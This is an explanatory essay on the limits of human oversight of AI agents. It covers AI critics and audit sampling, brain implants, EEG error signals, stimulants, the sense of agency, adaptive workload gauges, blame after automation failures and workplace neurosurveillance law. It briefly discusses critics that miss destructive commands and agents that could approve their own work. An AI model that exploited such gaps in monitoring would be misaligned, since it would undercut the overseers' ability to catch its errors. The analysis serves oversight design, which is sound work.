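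The usual reply is that judging a criticism can be easier than finding the flaw. An engineer might take an hour to discover that one line in 2,000 skips the last record in a file. Once a critic has pointed to the line, she can check it within a minute by running the program on a file with three records. The test result doesn't depend on the critic, so she doesn't need to trust the critic. DeepMind's raters had a similar safeguard, because the software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page it came from. They still had to decide whether the page was reliable and relevant.

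The reply holds best when a criticism is specific and the overseer can test it against something other than the AI's word. It is weaker when she has to know the rest of the work to judge the criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist thought an AI reviewer was right that a paper's code lacked a check, but had not read all the code and acknowledged that the check might be somewhere else. Confirming that something is absent can take as long as the original review.

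Breaking a question into parts can also make judging easier, but again only for some tasks. Xu and colleagues had an AI split difficult questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. On small samples, accuracy rose by 25 points for questions about long texts and by 10 points for factual searches, but did not rise for detecting deception. The researchers suggest this is because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, while the sign of deception was in how the AI behaved.

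The reply also covers only the criticisms that a critic makes. When the critic raises no objection, the engineer has nothing to test, and either the code is sound or the critic missed a fault. She can learn how often it misses faults only by examining work that it has passed. Conklin and colleagues propose a system that provides for such checks. It would keep every alert it handled without the operator for later audit, and would regularly require the operator to review a sample.

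Sampling works well when errors are common. About one in 13 of the confident ratings by DeepMind's fact-checker was wrong, so a careful review of 100 should find seven or eight mistakes. If one in 10,000 commands that a critic passes is destructive, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing none. An employer can plant destructive commands to find out sooner whether the critic catches them, but this tests the critic only on dangers that somebody has already thought of.

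## Could a brain–computer interface or brain stimulation make the overseer faster?

Unlike a decision aid, which changes the information an overseer receives, a brain–computer interface mostly changes how she sends her answer to the computer, so that she needs neither hand nor voice. For someone who can speak, the latest implants are still slower than talking, and if a decision takes most of a minute, even a perfect implant would save only about a second. Implants help a paralysed overseer far more.

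### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk started the implant company Neuralink in 2016. Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* describes his goal as a high-throughput connection to the brain, so that society could keep pace with AI. In an August 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he argued that a person communicates at less than one bit a second, averaged over a day, while an AI could communicate at terabits a second. He said that for the AI, waiting for a person to finish a sentence would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a million bits a second within five years. Fortune (2024) reported his prediction that in a year or two someone with an implant would outperform professional video-game players because of faster reactions.

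OpenAI makes a milder case in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which explains its investment in a company that develops brain interfaces. OpenAI expects these interfaces to let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".

Slow output can be a problem for an overseer. For example, an engineer may notice in a few seconds that three of her agents have misread the same requirement, but need a minute to type an explanation while the agents keep building on the mistake.

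Musk's daily average is weaker evidence. People communicate so little over 24 hours largely because they sleep, listen and think, and a faster channel would be idle during those hours. He also concedes that compressing a thought into a few words may help, because it forces people to work out what matters most, and he expects communication to become more verbose as data rates rise. An engineer often discovers what is wrong with a plan while trying to put her objection into words, so some of the time she spends composing a message is spent judging the plan.

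### How an implant produces text

Current implants record from brain areas that control movement and detect what a person is trying to do, not what the person has concluded. The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* explains that even implants that restore speech work this way, because talking requires the brain to send commands to the tongue and other muscles.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was paralysed and his speech was very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to say something, the system turns the attempt into text in three steps:

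1. The electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the sounds of English.
3. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the computer shows it on a screen.

He moves a cursor by imagining that he is moving his hand. A separate decoder has learned which patterns of brain activity correspond to each direction from a short daily exercise in which he steers towards targets.

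Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute. When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In everyday use, 53% of his sentences came out completely correct, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct.

Neuralink has since reported a higher speed. According to the Chinese news report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026), a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong. Another approach decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that one user typed 22 words a minute this way, with 1.6% of words wrong.

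Small error rates matter when the text is an instruction to an agent. If 5.8% of words are wrong and the errors are independent, a 12-word instruction has only a 49% chance of being entirely correct. If 0.8% are wrong, the chance is 91%. The remaining errors may also be hard to spot, because the language model is built to produce plausible sentences. For example, "delete the test database" could become "delete the latest database", which reads just as naturally. The engineer would have to reread her instruction before sending it, which would use up some of the time she had saved.

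### What a bit rate measures

Researchers often compare interfaces by how much information each selection carries. The usual formula, which the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues took from information theory, is

bits per selection = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

where N is the number of options and P is the probability that the system selects the one the user intended. Suppose an engineer can approve, refuse, pause the agent or ask for an explanation, and that the interface gets her choice right 90% of the time. The first term is 2 bits, the second subtracts 0.14 and the third subtracts 0.49, which leaves 1.37 bits. If she makes one selection a second, the rate is 1.37 bits a second.

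The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten prompts, so the formula overstates the information in approvals. The formula also treats a wrongly approved command as no worse than a wrongly refused one.

Tests of cursor control commonly use a grid of targets and a stricter formula, in which each wrong click cancels a correct one:

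bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports that Neuralink has set a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second, which the company says is faster than most people without a motor impairment. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts the typical rate with an ordinary mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for 9.8 bits, so the record would require just over one correct click a second. On a prompt with two buttons, each click would carry at most one bit. The record shows that people can hit small targets quickly with an implant, but approving a command only takes a click on a large button.

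Cursor rates have also risen much more slowly than Musk predicted. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* puts the company's best rate in July 2024 at 9.51 bits a second, so the record has risen 19% in a little over two years. A million bits a second would be about 88,000 times the current record.

Neuralink's competitor Paradromics reports a much higher rate, over 200 bits a second, in *Think Fast*. But this measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person communicates with it. Extra capacity could make decoding more accurate or let an implant distinguish more intended movements.

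### Which part of the delay gets shorter?

An output device shortens only the last part of an overseer's response, the time to act. Neuroengineer Kip Ludwig estimated in an interview with The Verge that an implant could in theory cut about 200 milliseconds from a person's reaction time, roughly the time a command takes to go from the brain through the nerves and produce a movement.

This would reduce a 45-second review to 44.8 seconds for the engineer with 20 agents. She could handle 80.4 requests an hour instead of 80, while 120 arrive. Even if clicking took a full second and the implant eliminated that second, she could handle only about 82. The implant also wouldn't help when a request arrived while she was deciding about another, because the central bottleneck delays her choice and the implant speeds up only what follows it.

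An implant could save more time when she has to write something. The table shows how long a 40-word correction would take, assuming 40 words a minute for ordinary typing and 150 for ordinary speech:

| Method | Words per minute | Time for 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor by implant to pick letters and words | 12 | 3 min 12 s |
| Typing by implant | 22 | 1 min 49 s |
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 1 min |
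| Speech implant, everyday use | 56 | 43 s |
| Speech implant, Neuralink's trial | 75 | 32 s |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 16 s |

The first row comes from The Verge's interview with Brad Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, who took 77 seconds to write a 16-word answer.

An engineer who can talk would save more time with a microphone than with any of these implants, and wouldn't need brain surgery. For an engineer who can't speak or use her hands, a speech implant could cut the time from minutes to well under a minute. She might then supervise agents as effectively as her colleagues, but no faster.

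Future implants might decode what an overseer wants to say before she tries to say it, perhaps by recording from brain areas involved in inner speech. This could eventually be faster than talking, but she would still have to read and understand the agents' work first.

### Braking before the foot moves

The time to act matters more in emergencies. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 people in a driving simulator drove 20 metres behind another car at 100 km/h. The car in front occasionally braked hard. The researchers recorded EEG and the electrical activity of leg muscles, and trained a classifier to recognise when a driver was about to brake.

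One study estimated that a system that detects a driver's intention to brake from EEG could start braking about 130 milliseconds before the driver's own action took effect. This would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres, which could prevent a collision. A later experiment, in which 20 people drove a real car on a test track, found similar brain signals. *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving* (Nguyen and Chung, 2019) reported a much longer warning of about 600 milliseconds, with 91% accuracy, from ten people in a simulator. A signal that early may partly reflect the driver seeing the brake lights, before the driver has decided how to respond.

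False alarms would be a serious problem on the road. If a detector checked once a second and were wrong 1% of the time, the car would brake needlessly 36 times an hour. Blankertz and colleagues suggest using the signal to tighten the seat belts instead, which would be less dangerous.

They also warn that preparing to move is not the same as a final decision. A driver may start to brake, then realise it would be better to steer around the obstacle. A system that acts on the first signal takes away the driver's last chance to change her mind and makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result.

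### Sorting pictures by brain response

Brain signals can also reveal what a person has noticed without a deliberate command. Rapid image triage uses them to search large collections of pictures, such as aerial photographs. Software cuts a large photograph into small ones and shows them to an analyst, typically at two to ten a second, according to *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*. When she sees what she is looking for, her brain produces a P300, a change in voltage that begins roughly 300 milliseconds later. A classifier scores each picture by her brain's response to it, and she then looks more closely at the highest-scoring ones.

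A button would be less precise at ten pictures a second. If she takes half a second to press it, five more pictures have gone by. Because her delay varies from one press to the next, the software can't reliably tell which picture she meant.

Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006) tested the method on five people in *Cortically Coupled Computer Vision for Rapid Image Search*. After the software had sorted 2,500 pictures by brain response, 92% of the targets were among the first 250. If 50 of the pictures contained targets, the first 250 would include 46 targets and 204 false alarms, and the other 2,250 would include four targets. The rapid viewing takes a little over four minutes. If a careful look takes two seconds per picture, checking the top 250 brings the total to about 12 minutes, compared with 83 minutes for checking all 2,500.

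Some of the gain may not require EEG. In *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that people searched an image more accurately when its segments were shown in rapid succession than when they searched the full image for the same total time. A fair test of EEG would therefore compare it with a simpler way of reporting targets, using the same rapid presentation for both.

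The method also needs targets to be rare, around 10% of the pictures, to produce a P300, according to *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting*. That suits oversight, where errors are usually rare. But a single response is noisy. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection*, tried to improve detection by showing three pictures at once and making each target appear three times.

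The most important limit is what a person can recognise in a fraction of a second. In an experiment from *Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems*, people saw five photographs a second for ten minutes at a time and looked for objects such as chairs, doors and stairs. An overseer could use this method to check whether an AI system has missed vehicles in aerial photographs, but not to check commands, because reading 12 words takes about three seconds at an ordinary pace, and whether a command is dangerous may depend on a file she hasn't seen.

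### Correcting a robot by noticing its mistake

An error-related potential is a change in a person's EEG that occurs within a few hundred milliseconds of perceiving a mistake, including one made by a machine. The person doesn't have to do anything to produce it, so an overseer could in principle correct a robot just by watching it.

Ferrez and Millán (2008), in *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain-Computer Interaction*, tested how reliably software could detect this signal from a single event. Their classifier, trained on data recorded up to three months earlier, recognised 79.2% of errors and 83.5% of correct actions in five people. This is encouraging because many EEG classifiers do badly when tested on a different day, but the classifier still raised a false alarm for about one correct action in six.

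If 3% of an agent's actions were wrong, 1,000 actions would include 30 errors. The classifier would detect about 24 of them and raise 160 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct. If half the actions were wrong, as can happen in an experiment, 83% of its alarms would be correct.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) used the signal to control a robot in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*. A person watched the robot reach for one of two objects, and if the software detected an error response, the robot switched to the other. The software sometimes misclassified the person's brain activity, but that mistake could produce a second error response. In a later analysis of the recordings, using both responses made classification much more accurate.

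Knowing that one option is wrong is enough to identify the right one when there are only two, but with more options the person has to give further information. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), DelPreto and colleagues had seven people supervise a robot that chose among three targets for a drill. An error response in the person's brain activity or a hand gesture stopped the robot, and the person then used gestures to select the correct target. The robot's choices improved from about 70% correct to more than 97%. Gestures must account for part of this improvement, because the brain signal could not indicate which target was correct.

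These systems work because the person knows the right answer in advance and can see at once that the robot is moving towards the wrong one. A subtle bug in an agent's code has no such obvious sign, and if she doesn't recognise an error, her brain is unlikely to produce a useful error signal. The method could speed up an attentive overseer's response, but it can't be expected to help one who has misunderstood what she is looking at.

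### Can stimulation keep people alert?

Brain stimulation is meant to help with noticing, the first part of the delay. The most common method in this research is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the head. To control for expectations, researchers give other participants sham stimulation, usually by turning the current on only briefly so that they feel the same tingling.

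Some early results were promising. In *Enhancing Vigilance in Operators with Prefrontal Cortex Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2014), Nelson, McKinley and colleagues found that 19 people detected more targets in a long monitoring task with real stimulation than with sham. McIntire and colleagues (2014) compared tDCS with caffeine in 30 people who stayed awake all night. Stimulation prevented a decline in vigilance and left people feeling less tired than caffeine did. Each group had only about ten people, so this is weak evidence that stimulation works better than caffeine, and the study didn't test rested people.

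Other experiments have found no benefit, including one that Jacoby and Lavidor (2018) reported in *Null tDCS Effects in a Sustained Attention Task*. They argued that learning during the experiment can complicate the results. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) reviewed many kinds of mental task and concluded that a single session of stimulation had no reliable effect on healthy people's cognition. Critics objected to how they selected and combined the data, so their review doesn't rule out an effect on vigilance, but it does make a large and dependable one less likely.

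Stimulation seems physically safe within the usual limits. A 2016 review by Bikson and colleagues found no serious adverse effects in more than 33,000 sessions, although people often report itching, tingling or a headache. Stimulation can also make thinking worse. Steenbergen, Sellaro and colleagues (2016) found in *"Unfocus" on foc.us* that a commercial headset impaired healthy people's working memory, which an engineer needs to keep track of several agents.

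### Caffeine and stronger stimulants

The evidence for drugs is better, especially in tired people. Lieberman, Tharion and colleagues (2002) gave caffeine or a placebo to 68 US Navy SEAL trainees who had gone 72 hours with almost no sleep. Doses of 200 and 300 milligrams, about two or three cups of coffee, improved their visual vigilance and reaction time. But Drake and colleagues (2013) found that 400 milligrams of caffeine taken six hours before bedtime shortened sleep by more than an hour, which could leave an overseer less alert the next morning.

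Modafinil, a prescription drug for narcolepsy, also keeps people awake. Repantis and colleagues (2010) concluded in a systematic review that it moderately improves attention in rested people and helps more after a night without sleep. But when people took repeated doses over longer periods of sleep loss, they stayed awake while their performance deteriorated, and they may have become overconfident about how well they were performing. Overconfidence is particularly bad in an overseer, who needs to know when she is no longer fit to judge. Modafinil can also cause headaches and insomnia, and amphetamines carry a risk of dependence.

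More effort doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Not So Smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or a placebo before asking them to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but the quality of their effort fell. Reviewing an agent's plan is probably closer to this task than to watching a screen for a rare signal.

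Even a drug that completely prevented the vigilance decrement might do little about complacency. The participants in the flight-simulator experiments were busy with other tasks when they missed the software's failures, and a stimulant could have made them concentrate even harder on those tasks. Employers also have a simpler way to prevent the vigilance decrement, which is to schedule regular rests. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who measured the decrement in the 1940s, found that alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests could prevent it, as could amphetamine.

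## Is an overseer whose mind is monitored still the one deciding?

A stimulant or an implant leaves an overseer with the same decisions to make, but an adaptive system that reads her mental state can change which decisions reach her. Whether she is still the one deciding then depends on whether she feels in control, whether she is in control, and whether others can fairly hold her responsible for the result.

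The answers often differ. An engineer who approves a dangerous command without reading it may feel in control without controlling anything, and she is still partly to blame because she could have read it. If software had hidden the warning she needed, she might feel just as much in control but deserve no blame. A paralysed person who steers a cursor by implant may control it well and still find it hard to believe that she is moving it.

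### Measuring the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its results. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but people may give the answer they think the researcher expects. Intentional binding is a less direct measure. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than when something else moves their finger. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

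Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a plane on a fixed route. When another aircraft got in the way, the plane needed a new heading. The researchers varied how much of this the computer did:

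| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, showing whether the new heading had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated the delay. With each additional step the computer took over, they judged the delay to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause of the manoeuvre.

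The third condition closely resembles an approval prompt, because the computer prepares everything and the person only presses a button. Participants pressed the same button in the first three conditions, so the difference must come from what happened before the press. Clicking to approve a decision apparently does little to make it feel like one's own if software has done the rest.

The sample was small, at thirteen people, and automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. In the fully automatic condition, participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of their own keypress, which may explain some of the change. Berberian and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two measures within each person (−0.84 on average), but each person contributed only four data points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation would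 correlate like this. Psychologists also dispute what binding measures. Marc Buehner (2012) found a similar effect when people watched a machine press the button, so binding may reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what acted.

Other research shows that people's sense of agency depends on having a choice. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, coercive instructions weaken the sense of agency of both those who follow them and those who give them. This sense is strongest when people have many options and weakest when they have only one. An aid that narrows ten options to two may therefore speed up an overseer's choice but make it feel less like her own. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that the sense of control also depends on how reliable the assistance is.

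A weak sense of agency could be a practical problem. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that operators cope badly with failures partly because they no longer feel in control of the equipment. Agency is also linked to feelings of responsibility and regret, which may give people a reason to check. But Berberian and colleagues left open whether making people feel more in control also improves their performance. The low ratings in their experiment were accurate because participants contributed less, so raising ratings without giving people more to decide would make the ratings less accurate.

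### When the feeling is wrong

People can also feel in control of something they don't control. For a bachelor's thesis, *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, van Acken (2012) led participants to believe they were moving a virtual hand through a brain–computer interface. The movements were preprogrammed, so any agency participants reported was an illusion.

Real interfaces can produce a subtler error, in which people seem to take credit for the software's corrections. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, people usually felt less agency when the screen showed something different from what the software had decoded from their brains. But their sense of agency could stay high if the difference corrected an action they had controlled poorly. If the same happens in oversight, an aid that quietly fixes an engineer's mistakes could make her feel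 more capable while she contributes less. This is a large extrapolation from simple movements, but researchers could test it by asking reviewers which corrections were their own.

The feeling of agency does sometimes reflect how much control people have. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, had people control a robotic hand by imagining movements, and those who had less control over it felt less agency. The missing bodily sensations did not seem to affect how much agency people felt, but the way they send the command may. In *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements* (2019), people felt more agency over a virtual arm when they moved it by imagining a movement than when the interface relied on the visual areas of the brain.

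### Did I do that?

Brain signals are noisy and slow to decode, so designers add software that compensates for errors. This can leave users unsure whether they acted. Suppose a person steers a wheelchair with her brain signals and it swerves left around a table. She may have steered it, or the obstacle-avoidance software may have taken over just as she was thinking of turning. If the wheelchair doesn't indicate when control switches, she cannot tell which happened, because both would have produced the same turn. An engineer could face the same doubt if an agent pauses just as she starts to worry about it. She may think her command stopped it when an overload gauge did.

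Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether using a brain–computer interface is an action in the ordinary sense. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) point out that a device produces the effect and the person's body need not move. This is a problem for law, which often defines an action as a willed bodily movement. *When Thinking is Doing* recommends broadening that definition and treating most of what people do through these interfaces as conventional action. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues that behaviour through present interfaces does not meet the conditions for intentional physical action.

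The broader definition seems better for oversight. The man with ALS who used a speech implant to keep his full-time job was plainly acting when he wrote a message. He meant to write it, could have stopped, and could correct the words before anyone read them, and these facts matter more than whether a muscle moved.

One user interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?* summed up her experience as "I can make a machine do it." But the study found that being active was not enough to make people feel like the agent. The interface also had to produce the result they intended, and they had to see it as a tool that could not have done the task without them.

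An implant that advises its user is closer to a workload gauge. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an experimental implant that warned them of seizures. The implant could strengthen a person's sense of self and control, but it could also cause severe distress and a feeling of lost control. The interviews show that a device can disturb someone's sense of control just by telling her about her own brain, but six patients can't show how engineers would react to a workload warning, which is much less alarming.

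### Is an error signal a decision?

Some robots reverse a choice when an observer's brain registers it as a mistake. The observer has vetoed the choice in the sense that the robot would have continued without her, but it is doubtful that she decided to veto it.

The veto is arguably a decision, because it depends on her own standards. She knew which object was correct, and if the task had been different, a different movement would have produced the signal. She also agreed beforehand to let the signal control the robot, much as someone can authorise a bank to block unusual payments.

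The case that the overseer is not the one deciding is stronger. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* distinguishes mental processes, such as wanting or imagining something, from doings, which are mental processes that a person acts on. Deliberately imagining a hand movement to steer a cursor is a doing, even though the person makes no visible movement. An error signal appears in the overseer's brain whether or not she wants to stop the robot, and the software, rather than the overseer, acts on it.

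To test whether she is deciding, we can ask if she could notice the mistake and let it pass for a good reason. Suppose the robot reaches for the wrong box because the right one is about to fall. She may be glad of this a second later, but her brain has already triggered the veto. If she had to press a button, she could have waited. The signal therefore reflects a quick judgement rather than a decision, and she is responsible for the result mainly because she agreed to connect it.

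Designers can return the decision to her by using the signal only to pause the robot. She can choose what happens next, as people did with gestures in the drilling experiment. A needless pause usually does little harm, whereas reversing the robot's choice can turn a correct action into a wrong one.

### Who sets the threshold?

Choosing the threshold at which an adaptive system takes work away can look like a technical matter, but it involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Let p be the probability that she is overloaded, according to the gauge. Let M be the harm of leaving her with the work when she is overloaded, and F the harm of taking it away when she is not. Intervening does less expected harm than waiting if

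p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the engineer's employer thinks a missed overload is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, so the threshold should be 10%. The engineer may think the two are equally bad, because a needless intervention hands a risky command to software while she is fit to judge it. Her threshold would then be 50%. If the gauge estimates a 30% chance of overload, the software takes over the command under the employer's threshold, but she keeps it under her own. A more accurate gauge would produce fewer estimates between 10% and 50%, but it wouldn't settle who is right about the harms.

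Researchers and contractors set the rules in the experiments on adaptive automation. An operator would have had little basis for disputing a change that even some of the DARPA teams couldn't explain. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review of clinical research, found that studies rarely discuss ethical principles or patients' perspectives in depth.

Mourad (2026), in *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, proposes a more ambitious loop that would predict when a person is about to lose focus and intervene to keep her in her best state for the task. In ordinary neurofeedback, people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a measure of it, but in his proposal "the system, not the user, selects the action". He also wants the system to preserve consent and reversibility, and describes the goal as a person's sovereignty over her own cognitive states.

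The proposal is a hypothesis without data, and its two aims could conflict. The loop would serve the engineer's sovereignty only if "best" meant best by her standards. An employer who defined performance as approvals per hour could use the same loop to keep her in a state where she approves quickly.

At a minimum, the engineer should be able to see when the aid is on and which requests it has taken from her, look at those requests, and take them back. Meaningful oversight requires that the relevant facts reach her, and she can't ask about a request she doesn't know exists.

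A right to refuse the system's interventions has a serious drawback. The system intervenes when it estimates that the overseer is in poor condition to judge, and a tired person may not recognise this herself. If she can always override the system, it may fail when she most needs it, but without any override she has no remedy for a false alarm.

One solution is for her to agree to the rules while she is rested, including when she may not override them. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party makes the same kind of choice. But the comparison holds only if she had a real say in the rules and whoever takes over is fit to decide. An overload alarm should therefore send risky commands to a colleague or make the agents wait, not let the agents approve their own work. Slowing the agents down, as Wilson and Russell's system did with aircraft, also lets her keep every decision.

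### Spectacles, checklists and staff

A common reply to these worries is that tools and other people have always shaped judgement. A pharmacist sees the label through her spectacles, follows a checklist someone else wrote, and relies on a technician to bring her the prescriptions that need attention. A government minister reads only what her staff put in front of her. People still regard the pharmacist and the minister as the ones deciding.

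The reply refutes the strongest version of the worry, because if any outside influence on attention meant that a person wasn't deciding, nobody would ever have decided anything. An adaptive aid may also leave someone more in charge, as glasses do, by letting her notice what she would otherwise have missed.

But the comparisons don't all support the same conclusion. Spectacles sharpen every label in the same way and aren't designed to influence what she approves. She would notice at once if they stopped working, and she can take them off. A checklist can leave out something important, but she can read all of it. An adaptive system changes what she sees from minute to minute, based on a signal she can't perceive. It also acts without her doing anything, so it fails the test that the interviewed users applied to tools.

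A minister's staff are a closer comparison. A good assistant notices when the minister is exhausted and holds back the less urgent papers. The minister still decides because she can ask what he held back, question his choice and replace him if he chooses badly. When she can't do these things, people start to say that her staff are running the department.

If an overseer has the minister's powers over her adaptive aid, she is therefore still the one deciding. Many workers would not have those powers because their employer owns the aid, which makes it more like an assistant appointed by the minister's rival.

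### Responsibility without power

An overseer can be blamed for an automated system's failures even when she had little control over them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the computer's protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the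 warning resumed. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The official report described a combination of causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the software has still met that standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

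An approval prompt can have the same effect. If a coding agent deletes a database, the log records the agent's request and the engineer's approval, but probably not that she had 1.5 times as many requests as she could review.

Elish doesn't deny that operators make mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and a misleading reading made the level seem too high. Elish's cases also don't show that operators always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find its cause before the accidents became widely known.

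The hardest case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down, and the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that her phone had distracted her. The board also criticised Uber for inadequate measures against automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It is fair to hold her partly responsible, since she could have watched the road, but much less fair to hold her solely responsible, because her employer had given her a task at which people predictably fail.

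Brain monitoring could shift blame toward the overseer or her employer. A record that an engineer's attention had dropped at 2:03 p.m. would be powerful evidence against her, even if the reading was wrong. But if the same record showed two hours of overload alarms while her employer kept sending requests, it would be evidence that the employer knew she was overloaded. A court or a manager may hear about only one of these, depending on who holds the data. An overseer should therefore have access to her own record and a log of what the system hid from her and when.

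### What an employer may do with brain data

Employers can easily put sensors bought for safety to other uses. Sosa Navarro (2026), in *Workplace Neurosurveillance*, discusses the legal scholar Allan McCay's warning that law firms could one day bill clients for units of measured attention. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026), in *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, expect employers to have strong reasons to push workers towards devices that monitor or stimulate the brain. They warn that workers who refuse could face discrimination, and that others might feel compelled to use the devices to keep up with colleagues or AI agents.

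Disciplining people based on a gauge would be especially unfair because the gauge makes errors. If it raised a false alarm in 10% of calm minutes, an engineer who stayed calm for an entire eight-hour day would have 48 alarms on record. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* recommends showing support staff only minimal indicators of an operator's state, and not reusing raw EEG for discipline, productivity scores or judgements about employability. These limits may also make the gauge more useful, since workers who fear punishment have a reason to game it or leave it at home.

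Consent alone is a weak safeguard. As Sosa Navarro explains, an employee depends on the person asking for her consent, so she may not give it freely. Privacy law allows some intrusions, such as checking drivers for drowsiness, to prevent serious harm. The same reasoning might justify monitoring an engineer who approves changes to a hospital's systems, but probably not one who approves changes to a shopping website.

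In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that addresses many of these problems. Its main provisions for work are:

- Employers should introduce the technology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them.
- Each worker must actively opt in and can opt out at any time.
- Employers may not use the data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, or collect it outside working hours.
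- Employers may not share it outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis.

The recommendation also covers eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when used to infer mental states, so an employer can't avoid it by replacing EEG with an eye-tracking camera. The recommendation is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, but it could influence later laws.

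Joint decisions would give workers some say over the threshold. The right to opt out is harder to combine with safety. An organisation can't rely on a gauge to protect a hospital's systems if half its engineers decline to wear one, but if it makes the gauge a condition of the job, the choice is no longer fully voluntary. Triggering help by the length of the queue largely avoids this conflict because queue length can be measured without anyone wearing a gauge.

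Binding laws cover only parts of the problem. Chile has amended its constitution to protect brain activity, and France's Civil Code limits brain imaging to medicine, research and expert evidence in court. Four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. These are mostly consumer laws, and not all of them protect employees. California's does, but Colorado's privacy act excludes people acting in an employment context. Senators introduced a federal bill, the MIND Act, in September 2025, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025). Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf still described it as a proposal in August 2026.

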